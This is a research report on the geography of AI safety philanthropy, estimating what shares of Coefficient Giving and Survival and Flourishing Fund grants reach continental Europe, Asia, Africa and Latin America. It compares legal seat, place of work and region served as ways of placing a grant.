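# How much AI safety philanthropy reaches countries outside the United States and United Kingdom

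## The funders, their grant records and three ways to place a grant

AI safety philanthropy is money that private donors give to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some donors worry that people will use AI systems to build weapons, others that the systems will escape their developers' control. Their money pays for technical research into how AI systems behave and how to control them, policy work aimed at governments, and courses, fellowships and conferences that bring newcomers into the field. The term excludes government funding for safety research and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

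Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, has used the name Coefficient Giving since 2025. Its grants include $2,587,634 to the University of California, Berkeley for computing power, $1,650,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, and $200,000 to Epistea, a Czech association, for a conference. It also paid $500,000 for a leadership training programme and $37,000 for improvements to an AI benchmark, a standard test of what AI systems can do.

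Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom receive most of the money that outsiders can trace. It is hard to tell how much reaches continental Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, because the funders who publish their grants mostly don't publish where the grants go.

### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds in which about a dozen part-time evaluators recommend grants. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has provided most of the money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organisation, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

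The amounts in the table below come from the 1 November version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a funder, a platform where people post public grant proposals. "Est." marks a figure that Manifund estimated or extrapolated. "Plan" marks a target, ceiling or expectation stated by the funder.

| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Individual grants public? |
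|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m (232 grants) | $1bn (plan) | Yes, with gaps |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m (est.) | No list of its AI grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60m | $200m (plan) | In part |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | Up to $100m (plan) | Has a grants page |
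| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish foundations, over a dozen donors | No figure | $100m (plan) | Names some grantees |
| SFF | Tallinn; Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35m (88 grants) | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform on SFF's model | $0 | $45m (plan) | Not yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | $15m (est.) | $40m (private communication) | Only those that pass through Manifund |
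| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m (27 grants) | $20m (est.) | Lists awardees |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation | About $0 | $11m (est.) | Yes, with gaps |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin foundation of the investor Jan Beckers | No figure | $10m (est.) | Names some grantees |
| Manifund | Public grant platform | $6m (144 projects) | $8m (est.) | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF until August 2026) | EA Funds | $1.2m (20 grants) | $4m (est.) | LTFF's grants, with gaps |

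The figures in the 2026 column are much less certain than those in the 2025 column. Coefficient's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of it will go to risks other than AI, and Macroscopic's ceiling of $100 million also covers animal welfare. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target and now says only that 2026 will be bigger than 2025. SFF's 2026 figure is the most certain, because its evaluators have already made their recommendations. One 2025 figure is also uncertain, since Macroscopic's $30 million comes from a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

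The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient accounts for 72% (own calculation). That sum is rough, and Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows. For instance, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025. Regranting, in which one grantmaker passes on money it received from another, is common. In 2025, Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. It therefore makes more sense to calculate shares of one funder's total than of the combined sum.

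Coefficient would still be the largest funder after any correction of this kind, so the share of funding that reaches countries outside the United States and United Kingdom depends mostly on where its grants go. If a funder of Manifund's size sent half its money to Africa, that share would change by about half a percentage point.

Coefficient's total depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund's $409 million combines $324.3 million from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85.0 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient has said that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. For that year, $10 million for Asia would be 3.1% of the $324.3 million, 2.8% of the $351 million or 2.4% of the $409 million (own calculation). Manifund also saw the 2025 figure for the catastrophic risks fund fall from $97.0 million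 to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the date or category of some grants.

Where a funder is based is a poor guide to where its money goes. Macroscopic is Swiss, but nothing in its stated programme favours Switzerland. The Berlin foundation behind the GTR fund has no geographic focus, though its past grantees include Safe AI Germany. Astralis is the only funder in the table with a stated interest in regions outside the United States and United Kingdom. It wants to build AI safety capacity in Asia, including China, and governance capacity in Europe, and its named grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. It expects to mobilise about $100 million in 2026 but publishes no totals on its own site, which makes its funding hard to count.

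Some funders require or favour particular locations. Mercor, a company that set up a $5 million safety fund in September 2026, accepts applicants only from the US and UK. The Foresight Institute's grants for AI and science favour people who will work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Manifund's bulletin describes both programmes but leaves them out of its main table.

### What the grant records hold

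Foundations in other fields record the geography of their grants, so a country field would not be an unusual request. The Gates Foundation (2021) database entry for a $301,536 grant has separate fields for the region served ("America") and the grantee's location (Oakland, California). Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database* includes the geographic area served for newer grants.

For AI safety, the grant lists that matter most are those published by Coefficient, SFF and EA Funds. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which includes the LTFF's grants, had 1,591 entries from 2017 to 2025 across all its funds. Manifund puts every proposal it hosts online. Two compilations gather records from many funders. Vipul Naik created the older one, the Donations List Website, and Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* explains how it works. Manifund launched the newer one, Trace, in August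 2026.

| Record | What an entry holds | Country? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (list of July 2025, under its old name) | Grant title, organisation, focus area, amount, date | No column |
| SFF (2025 round) | Source of the money, organisation, recommendation by each group of evaluators, total, receiving charity, purpose | No column |
| EA Funds | Fund, date, grantee, amount | No filter |
| Manifund | A public project proposal and the money it raised | None described |
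| Donations List Website | Donor, recipient, cause area, and in some cases who influenced the gift | None described |
| Trace | Funder, recipient, cause area, amount | None described |

The site may offer more than the tutorial describes, since Rice wrote the tutorial before the site's planned launch at the end of 2019. The underlying tables may also hold more than the pages show. But nobody can select a country, such as Kenya, in any of the three funders' lists and see a total.

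A grant's title sometimes names the country. Open Philanthropy's list includes a grant for public health surveys in India and another for farm animal welfare in Taiwan. But the AI grants on the same list have titles like "Compute Resources for AI Safety Research", so the reader has to know where the recipient is based. This works well enough for recipients in Berkeley but badly for EA Funds grants, where the recipient may be a private individual.

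Filtering the category column for the AI label can also exclude AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Czech organisation Epistea $200,000 for an AI safety conference, but filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" rather than "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Conferences and training programmes are a natural way to support a country with few established research groups, so a narrow definition of AI safety could well leave out a larger share of the funding for smaller regions than of the funding for the United States.

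The records also don't always show how much a funder paid. One version of Open Philanthropy's AI list shows the Austin grant without an amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives recommended amounts, which can differ from the amounts paid. Of the $34.33 million in that round, $9.71 million (my sum of two lines in the announcement) was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. A new group far from the main donor circles might find that condition harder to meet than a well-known one in California. If so, totals based on recommendations would overstate how much money reaches regions with few donors.

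Trace is the most convenient place to start, since anyone can download all of its data. It covered $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants at launch, and had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants by November 2026. Two features limit its use for placing grants by country. AI assigns most of the cause tags, which Manifund says may be inaccurate, and Trace fills gaps with lump-sum guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists $47 million over the fund's lifetime but itemises only 9% of it. The other 91% has no recipients listed, so nobody can place it in any country. Trace also puts that fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's bulletin puts it at $40 million. Some older entries come from the Donations List Website, whose data Naik calls preliminary and not fully vetted, and whose cause tagging Rice says was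 somewhat ad hoc.

Three earlier analyses used these records, but none sorted the money by country. One added up the major funders' AI safety spending for each year from 2014 to 2024. Another sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants by research agenda, mostly using the grants' titles. The third used the websites of the organisations in SFF's 2025 round to assign each to one or two causes. The same methods can be used to sort grants by country, because someone who can look up what an organisation works on can usually look up where it works too.

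### Legal seat, place of work, region served

Even if the records had a country column, it wouldn't be obvious which country to enter, because the organisation that receives the money is often not the team that does the work.

The usual reason is fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status. SFF shows these arrangements in a column for the receiving charity. In the 2025 round, Ashgro, an American sponsor, was the receiving charity for seven recommendations and half of an eighth. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received the $369,000 meant for the ILINA Program, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received the money for the Centre for AI Security and Access.

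Tax law has the same effect. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, runs its global organisation as a Dutch charity. Americans can't deduct direct donations to it from their taxes, so it advises those who want the deduction to give to PauseAI US, a separate American charity, and state a non-binding preference for the global organisation. A donation meant for the Dutch charity then appears in the American charity's accounts. Large foundations can avoid this by using a certificate that treats the Dutch charity as equivalent to an American one, but most smaller donors can't.

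There are three reasonable ways to place a grant:

- By *legal seat*, meaning the country where the receiving charity has its registration.
- By *place of work*, meaning the country where most of the funded team works.
- By *region served*, meaning the country or region whose people, officials or researchers the project is supposed to reach.

The three ways can place the same grant in three different parts of the world. In an invented example, a team of five runs a course on AI policy for officials in Indonesia and Vietnam. Four work in Prague and one in London. They have no charity of their own, so a fiscal sponsor in California receives their $300,000 grant. The legal seat is the United States, the place of work is the Czech Republic, and the region served is Asia.

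Suppose the funder gave $3 million that year and everything else went to American teams working on American policy. By legal seat, it sent nothing abroad. By place of work, it sent 10% of its money to continental Europe and nothing to Asia. By region served, it sent 10% to Asia and nothing to Europe. All three statements are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without the rule behind it, will get the wrong idea.

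Real grants get close to this. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the receiving charity. The record for this one grant combines a British city, an American charity and a Chinese subject.

Legal seat is the easiest of the three to establish. The receiving charity's name often indicates its country, because legal forms differ. For example, "z.s." after Epistea's name stands for a Czech registered association, "e.V." marks a German one, and "Stichting" is Dutch for foundation. But the money for the Singapore AI Safety Hub goes to Impact Academy Limited, and a company with "Limited" in its name could come from Britain, Singapore or several other countries. A bigger problem is that legal seat exaggerates the American share wherever American sponsors receive grants on behalf of foreign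 teams. It does reliably show whose law and whose board control the money.

Place of work comes closest to what people ordinarily mean when they ask whether money reaches a country, because it reflects where salaries are paid. Finding it takes more research, usually on the team's own website, and remote teams complicate it. If no country has a majority of the team, the grant has no place of work. A grant should keep the country it had when the funder awarded it, so that later moves don't change the figures for earlier years. BlueDot, for example, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, a year after its $25.6 million grant from Coefficient.

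Region served is the most interesting measure for policy and training grants, but also the least reliable. It depends on the project's aims, which readers can't learn from a purpose field that says only "General support". Much technical research, such as work on better methods for inspecting neural networks, serves no particular region. Those grants belong in a separate group rather than under the region where the researchers live.

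### Regional boundaries and unplaced grants

Continental Europe here means every European country except the United Kingdom, so it includes Ireland and Switzerland. Russia counts as European and Turkey as Asian. Latin America includes Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean. Asia and Africa have their usual borders, except that Israel is grouped with Canada, Australia and New Zealand under "other countries". All four are rich, and three share a language with the main funders, so counting Israel as part of Asia, or putting all four in a "rest of the world" group, would make the money look more widely spread than it is. SFF's $101,000 for a University of Toronto research group therefore counts under "other countries" and not towards any of the four regions.

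Some grants can't be matched to a country and are classed as unplaced. The grantee may be a private person with a common name and no website, or the funder may have withheld the recipient's identity. This report keeps unplaced grants in the denominator, lists them on a separate line, and does not guess a country from a surname.

Leaving out the unplaced grants would mean assuming that their money is spread across the world in the same way as the rest, which may not be true. A large American university is easier to identify than a student in Lagos or São Paulo, so a disproportionate share of the unplaced money may well have gone to the four regions. But a funder may also keep a large grant private for reasons unrelated to geography, and that money could just as easily have gone to an American recipient.

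The records can give only a range for a region's share of a funder's giving. If a funder gave a total of *T*, of which *R* demonstrably went to a region and *U* remains unplaced, the region's share is between *R/T* and (*R + U*)*/T*. For example, if a funder gave $100 million, with $5 million placed in Asia and $10 million unplaced, Asia's share is between 5% and 15%. The upper end is unlikely because it requires every unplaced dollar to have gone to Asia, and those dollars can't also count toward Africa's share. Undisclosed giving is not included in *T* or *U*, so the true share could fall outside this range in either direction.

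## Survival and Flourishing Fund grants counted by country

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants are the easiest to place by country because its tables name both the applicant organisation and the charity that receives the money. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $34.33 million in 88 grants. About $2.01 million (5.9%) was for charities legally based in continental Europe. Africa and Asia each got about 1% when counted by where the teams work, but Africa got nothing when counted by legal seat. No recipient is identifiably Latin American. In the 2026 round, which was almost twice as large, Europe's share by legal seat rose only slightly, to 6.5%, while Asia's reached 2.6%.

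The regional totals and percentages below were calculated for this report from SFF's published amounts. SFF's tables contain no addresses, so each organisation's country is inferred from its legal form or place names in the tables or, failing that, from where it is generally known to work.

### How the 2025 round set its amounts

For every application, each evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. An evaluator might value the first $100,000 for a small group highly and the third $100,000 very little. Tallinn, the only funder in 2025, draws similar curves showing how much he would value letting each evaluator allocate another dollar. Software combines all these curves into a proposed amount for each applicant. The evaluators revise their curves as they talk to each other, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

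SFF had twelve evaluators in 2025, six in a Main Track and three each in a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. It also added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the evaluators' curves. SFF says the system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that everyone finds acceptable. The procedure doesn't mention countries, but a group in Prague or Nairobi needs at least one evaluator who knows and likes its work, though not broad support.

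The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees that evaluators will consider an application only if the applicant has won a speculation grant, a quick grant that SFF makes before a round finishes. According to Manifund, around 40 people now hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for making these grants, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. SFF deducts the speculation grant from the final recommendation. If the speculation grant was larger, the recipient keeps it.

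The 2025 recipients received $7.67 million in speculation grants. Those with a continental European payee received $250,000 of that, or 3.3%, well below their 5.9% share of the final recommendations. This could mean that the people making these quick grants know fewer European groups, but the sums are small, and one or two larger grants would have closed the gap. The ILINA Program, a Kenyan research programme on AI safety and governance, received $210,000 in speculation grants, more than half of its eventual total.

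The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it can support nonprofits in most countries, but not in those the US government has declared foreign adversaries, which include China, Russia and Cuba. It can normally support for-profit companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. An AI safety start-up in Bangalore or São Paulo would have to accept extra conditions, such as stricter commitments to open-source development, or find a charity to receive the money.

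### The 2025 round by legal seat

Six charities in continental Europe account for eight of the 88 grants.

| Receiving charity | Country | Project, if different | Recommended | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistea, z.s. | Czech Republic | ACS Research, Live Theory, Amplifying AI Safety | $864,000 | $376,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Switzerland | | $400,000 | $0 |
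| SaferAI | France | | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| Whistleblower Netzwerk, e.V. | Germany | OAISIS | $251,000 | $0 |
| Stichting Legal Safety Lab | Netherlands | | $101,000 | $0 |
| FABRIC Labs, z.s. | Czech Republic | | $85,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | | | $2,012,000 | $562,000 |

In this round, the money for continental Europe went to a handful of organisations in five countries. Almost half of it (47%) went to the two Czech associations, including $706,000 to one group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which works in Prague. None went to Southern Europe, the Nordic countries or Poland.

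The legal forms in the grantees' names support the Czech, German and Dutch placements. The names SaferAI and Simon Institute include no legal form, so those two are placed in France and Switzerland because they are known as Paris and Geneva organisations. Only the French and Swiss registers could confirm where the two are registered. If both received the money through American entities, the European share would drop to 3.8%.

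Asia's share by legal seat is either zero or 1.0%, depending on the country of Impact Academy Limited, which received the Singapore AI Safety Hub's $336,000. That country is uncertain. A 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund entry makes it less clear, because it lists Impact Academy Limited as receiving money through a foundation with a Scandinavian name, Stiftelsen Impact Academy.

The "other countries" group received about 0.5% of the round, with $101,000 going to the University of Toronto and $82,000 to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience in Israel. SFF has since split the Toronto grant with the University of Michigan, so half of it now goes to an American university. The rest of the round, about 93%, went to American and British payees, apart from a few small payees whose home country is unclear.

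### The 2025 round by place of work

In 33 of the 88 grants, the money goes to a charity other than the project or group that SFF chose to support. These grants total $11.8 million, or 34% of the round, excluding grants to a named laboratory or team within the charity. Most of these charities are American.

Part of the reason is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Ashgro tells prospective clients that donor-advised funds and private foundations often give only to American public charities. Legally, a project that Ashgro sponsors becomes Ashgro's own, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. In return, Ashgro keeps a percentage of the funding, starting at about 5%. For a foreign team, this is often cheaper and faster than setting up an American charity.

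Two grants change region when they are counted by where the team works instead of where the payee is legally based. ILINA's $369,000 is paid to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California, but counting by place of work makes it Africa's entire 1.1% share. The Singapore hub's $336,000 makes up Asia's entire 1.0% share. Either region's share would have been zero if that one application had failed.

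British work is counted as American on a larger scale. Grants for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, all British, went to American entities and totalled $2.04 million. That is slightly more than the total for continental European charities. Counting grants by legal seat therefore overstates the American share, and most of the excess belongs to Britain, with much less belonging to the four regions.

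Four grants are hard to place:

- AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research ($328,000) works on technical standards for AI, largely European ones. Koen Holtman is in the Netherlands, but the lab's other contributors may not be, and the payee is an American sponsor.
- The Future Society ($336,000) is an American nonprofit with a substantial European staff. It belongs to Europe only if that staff is the majority.
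- AI Safety Camp ($200,000) is an online research programme, paid through Ashgro, with organisers in several European countries. No single country may have a majority even though the continent does. For a regional count it seems right to add the countries together.
- The Centre for AI Security and Access ($325,000) receives its money through Rethink Priorities, whose own staff work remotely. Nothing in SFF's table indicates where the centre's team lives.

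A grant with a Czech or German payee may also fund a team that works elsewhere. Live Theory, Amplifying AI Safety and OAISIS, whose grants total $409,000, all have sponsors in continental Europe, but the table doesn't establish where their people work.

Continental Europe's share by place of work is 4.7% without those three projects and the four hard cases, and 9.3% with all seven. The share is most likely between 6% and 8%, because a European sponsor is decent evidence of a European team and at least some of the hard cases probably belong in continental Europe. Africa's share is between 1.1% and 2.0%, and Asia's is between 1.0% and 1.9%. Each upper figure applies only if the whole team of the Centre for AI Security and Access is in that region.

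Another 17 grants, worth $2.90 million or 8.4% of the round, have no identified country. Most are for small projects that receive their money through a sponsor. The largest are the Eisenstat Research Program ($593,000), Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000). If all 17 went to continental Europe, its share would be about 18%. If they all went to one of the other three regions instead, that region's share would be about 10%. Most of these projects are probably American, so the true shares should be close to the lower figures, which exclude these grants.

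Counting grants by the region they serve would raise Asia's share the most. The Oxford China Policy Lab's $719,000 is more than twice the Singapore hub's grant, and adding it would lift Asia to 3.1%. It is doubtful that the grant belongs there, since a lab in Oxford that studies China may be writing mainly for British and American officials. But SFF can't fund Chinese charities, so work of this kind is the main way its money can affect China. Both methods count at least ILINA's grant toward Africa, since ILINA works from the region and trains and employs researchers there.

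### AI grants only, and without matching pledges

The shares so far are percentages of the whole round, including money for biosecurity, longevity and other causes. About $29.4 million of the round went to AI, according to the analysis by cause mentioned earlier, which gave a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million. All the continental European grants concern AI except FABRIC's, which supports educational camps on a wider range of subjects.

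| Denominator | Continental Europe, by legal seat | Africa, by place of work | Asia, by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recommended ($34.33m) | 5.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Everything SFF expected to distribute ($34.92m) | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AI grants only (about $29.4m) | 6.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Matching pledges removed ($24.62m) | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The second row includes $0.59 million in speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations. None of that money went to recipients known to be in the four regions. The largest excess amounts went to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Secure AI Project.

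In 2025, matching pledges were no more of a problem for groups far from the main donors than for other groups. They made up 28% of the whole round and the same share of the money for continental European charities. Only $36,000 of the Singapore hub's $336,000 came as matching pledges, and ILINA had none.

The terms were also easier for the European groups than for some American ones. Each organisation chose a matching rate, between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for each dollar it raised elsewhere. ACS chose $1.50, so it needed $204,000 from other donors to claim its full $306,000. FAR AI, in Berkeley, chose 25 cents and needed almost $2.9 million to claim $719,000. All the European deadlines have passed, but SFF's list still shows the full pledges and does not record how much Tallinn paid.

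There may still be a bias against groups with no other donors to approach, which these figures can't show. Applicants who opted for a pledge got a boost in the evaluation, to reflect the outside money the pledge might attract. A group with no other donors would have had good reason not to opt in, and without the boost it would have received a smaller recommendation or none. SFF doesn't publish rejected applications.

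### Who backed the grants

SFF's table for 2025 also shows how much each track contributed to each grant. The Freedom Track, which had three evaluators, supplied 57% of the continental European money, including $689,000 of ACS's $706,000 and $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000. The Main Track supplied nearly all the rest, including the Simon Institute's entire $400,000.

The simulated average evaluator recommended $3.58 million across the round, including $116,000 for the Singapore hub and $87,000 for ILINA, but nothing for the eight continental European grants. European groups seem to have had one or two strong supporters each but little general support, while the Asian and African recipients had wider appeal. Alternatively, the Freedom Track may have already given the European groups as much as the average evaluator would have recommended. In either case, Europe's share in 2025 depended on very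 few people, and different evaluators could have produced a quite different figure.

A larger budget would not have changed the geographic distribution of grants much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations of budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. With $5 million more, continental European payees would have received $120,000, about 2.5% of the extra money listed. With $15 million more, they would have received $730,000, or 5.1%, including $300,000 for Whistleblower Netzwerk. Impact Academy, the Singapore hub's payee, would have received $70,000 in the first case and $170,000 in the second. These figures are approximate because the lists leave out small additional amounts, but they don't suggest that many European or Asian projects fell just below the cut-off.

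### The 2026 round

SFF recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million in its 2026 Main Round, compared with its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. SFF first announced a total of $64.58 million, then withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth over his public statements, and later lowered the total, which could change again.

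Recipients legally based in continental Europe get $4.14 million, or 6.5%. PauseAI's global organisation accounts for $1.50 million of that. The next largest recipients are the Legal Safety Lab, with $771,000, up from $101,000 a year earlier, and Simplex, with $647,000. The others are Tara Research, the Simon Institute, the French Center for AI Safety, the Technical University of Munich, the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, a conference at Tallinn University of Technology, PauseAI's German branch and two small projects under Epistea. SaferAI and OAISIS both had grants in 2025 but are not on this list.

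The 6.5% can be misleading, as two of Epistea's projects show. The grant to ACS, the Prague group, more than doubled to $1.58 million, but it no longer counts as European by legal seat because its payee is now Epistea US instead of the Czech association. Simplex's grant counts as European because its payee is the Czech association, although Simplex's main backer is the Astera Institute in California, where Simplex also appears to do most of its work.

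Counting ACS as European and Simplex as non-European raises Europe's share to 8.0%. If SFF had paid ACS through the Czech association, as it did in 2025, the share by legal seat would have been 9.1%. Changing the payee for this one group therefore affects Europe's share about as much as all the European grants outside the top three combined.

A grant's payee can also change after the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces it. One copy of SFF's grant table lists Principles of Intelligence as the payee for a $203,000 grant to the Agent Foundations Field Network, while SFF's homepage on another date listed the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk for the same grant. Repeating this count in a few months may therefore give slightly different shares by legal seat, even if no team has moved.

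The table below applies the same rules to both rounds. For place of work, the lower figure excludes hard cases and projects whose location is unclear because they have a regional sponsor, and the upper figure includes them. PauseAI's global organisation is a hard case because it has its seat in the Netherlands but its team may not be mostly European.

| Region | 2025, legal seat | 2025, place of work | 2026, legal seat | 2026, place of work |
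|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 5.9% | 4.7–9.3% | 6.5% | 5.6–9.4% |
| Asia | 0–1.0% | 1.0–1.9% | 2.6% | 1.5–2.8% |
| Africa | 0% | 1.1–2.0% | 0% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Latin America | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Other countries | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Europe's ranges for the two years overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that its share changed. Asia's funding did increase, at least in dollars. The Singapore hub, which used to need a sponsor, now has a company under its own name. That company receives $1.64 million, of which $970,000 is for the hub itself and $667,000 is for Neo Research, a project it sponsors. The 2026 figures by legal seat assume that Singapore AI Safety Hub, Ltd. has its seat in Singapore, as its name implies. In both rounds, all the Asian money goes to or through this hub, and there are no identifiable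 grants for India, Japan, South Korea or Indonesia.

Africa again has one recipient, ILINA. Its grant rose from $369,000 to $580,000, but the round's total grew faster, so Africa's share fell slightly. The "other countries" row for 2026 consists of Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian organisation for which SFF recommended $532,000.

Unplaced grants are a bigger problem in 2026 than in 2025. There are about 27, worth roughly $8.5 million, or 13% of the round. The largest is $1.17 million to Trustless TEE through the PBS Foundation. A single grant of that size would triple Africa's share or give Latin America its first grant, so the zeros and small percentages in the table are uncertain.

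No one seems to have sorted the 2026 round by cause as thoroughly as the 2025 one. A rough sort, which removes eight grants plainly about longevity, biosecurity, food supply in disasters, self-governing cities or the history of a research group, leaves $58.4 million. Europe's share by legal seat becomes 7.1%, Asia's 2.8% and Africa's, by place of work, 1.0%. These changes don't affect the order of magnitude.

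Matching pledges affect the count by country more in 2026, although they make up $9.0 million, or 14% of the round, half the proportion of the year before. They account for $459,000 of ILINA's $580,000, or 79%. ILINA's grant without pledges therefore fell from $369,000 to $121,000, although the total rose. Pledges make up 37% of the two Singapore grants and 7% of grants to payees in continental Europe. Removing all pledges lowers Africa's share of the round from 0.9% to 0.2% and Asia's from 2.6% to 1.9%, and raises Europe's share by legal seat to 7.1%.

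The worry about distant groups and matching pledges seems justified for ILINA in 2026, though the 2025 figures didn't support it. If ILINA asked for a pledge because other donors were ready to give, the condition may cost it nothing and could even bring in more money. Otherwise, most of SFF's largest African grant in these two rounds will go unpaid.

The table omits some applications that the 2026 evaluators wanted to fund. Manifund reports that Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF's operations, has admitted that it did not process them. The company hasn't listed these applications, so outsiders can't tell whether foreign applicants were affected more than American ones. SFF also hasn't published the results of its three themed rounds in 2026, but these cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so they should add little to AI safety funding in any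 region.

The two funders' money also goes to different places. Tallinn funds $34.10 million of the 2026 round and Moskovitz funds $29.03 million. Counted by where the work is done, with PauseAI included and Simplex left out, continental Europe gets 10.9% of Tallinn's money and 4.7% of Moskovitz's. Tallinn alone funds the grants to ILINA, the Singapore hub and Neo Research.

This doesn't show that Moskovitz is less interested in those regions. In the SFF table, Tallinn is also the only funder of several well-known American and British groups, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and gets $2.2 million. Moskovitz may have avoided organisations that already receive his money through Coefficient Giving. If so, the Asian and African groups missing from his side of the table should appear in Coefficient's grants.

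## Coefficient Giving's published grants outside the US and UK

No group identifiably based in Asia or Africa appears among the Coefficient Giving grants that outsiders can check individually. The absent groups include the ILINA Program and the Singapore hub, which only Tallinn funds in SFF's 2026 round. This is weak evidence that Coefficient doesn't fund such groups, because the grants outsiders can check are about a fifth of its relevant grants for 2025.

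About $1.8 million (0.4%) of what Coefficient gave in 2025 probably went to continental Europe, mostly for training programmes. Universities in Israel and Canada received $3.1 million (0.8%). Both figures cover only grants with a known recipient and date, so the true amounts are almost certainly higher. The sums and percentages are this report's own calculations from published amounts.

The $409.3 million that Manifund counts for 2025 consists of 189 grants from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which is not confined to AI. For 2026, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund had listed 75 grants ($240.6 million) by the start of November, and the Opportunities Fund had listed 13 ($46.3 million).

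The percentages below use the two funds' combined $409.3 million as the denominator unless another total is given, because the older grant lists sort grants by focus area, and the focus areas don't match the two funds exactly. For example, ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, received one grant under the AI heading in January 2025 and another for the same work under the catastrophic risks heading in June. Dividing by the AI fund alone would make every share about a quarter larger.

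### Finding and placing the grants

Most of the grants examined here come from two lists. One is the database of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which funds many of the grants Coefficient recommends. The database gives each grant's recipient, topic, date and amount. Two runs of entries, one for April and May 2025 and one for June, include 24 grants for AI or catastrophic risks.

The other is Open Philanthropy's own AI list from early 2025, which adds 21 grants. That list has no dates, but some grant titles include the year, and Good Ventures dates several of the other grants. The count stops at a grant to Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, because Good Ventures dates it to December 2024.

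The 45 grants total $98.0 million and make up 19% of the number of grants for 2025 and 24% of the money. Three more American grants from that year have their own pages and bring the total to 48 grants and $128.9 million. The estimates below exclude these three because they were found by searching for their names, so they are not part of a fair sample.

Recipients have announced two more grants. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a team at two Canadian universities. The ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* reports $1 million for AI safety research in Tübingen, Germany.

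A grant's stated purpose often helps to locate it geographically. According to Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, the grant to Training for Good pays for two cohorts of a seven-month fellowship and for general costs. The fellowship's name indicates that it serves the EU, but the description doesn't specify where the staff work.

A grant's purpose can also mislead readers about which country it went to. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop* describes a $56,915 grant for a workshop in Vancouver, held alongside an international machine learning conference. The recipient is American, and holding the workshop in Vancouver doesn't make this a grant to Canada.

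Coefficient sometimes pays foreign groups in their own currency, so the currency of an award is another clue to where the recipient is based. Some older grants can be used to test how reliable this clue is.

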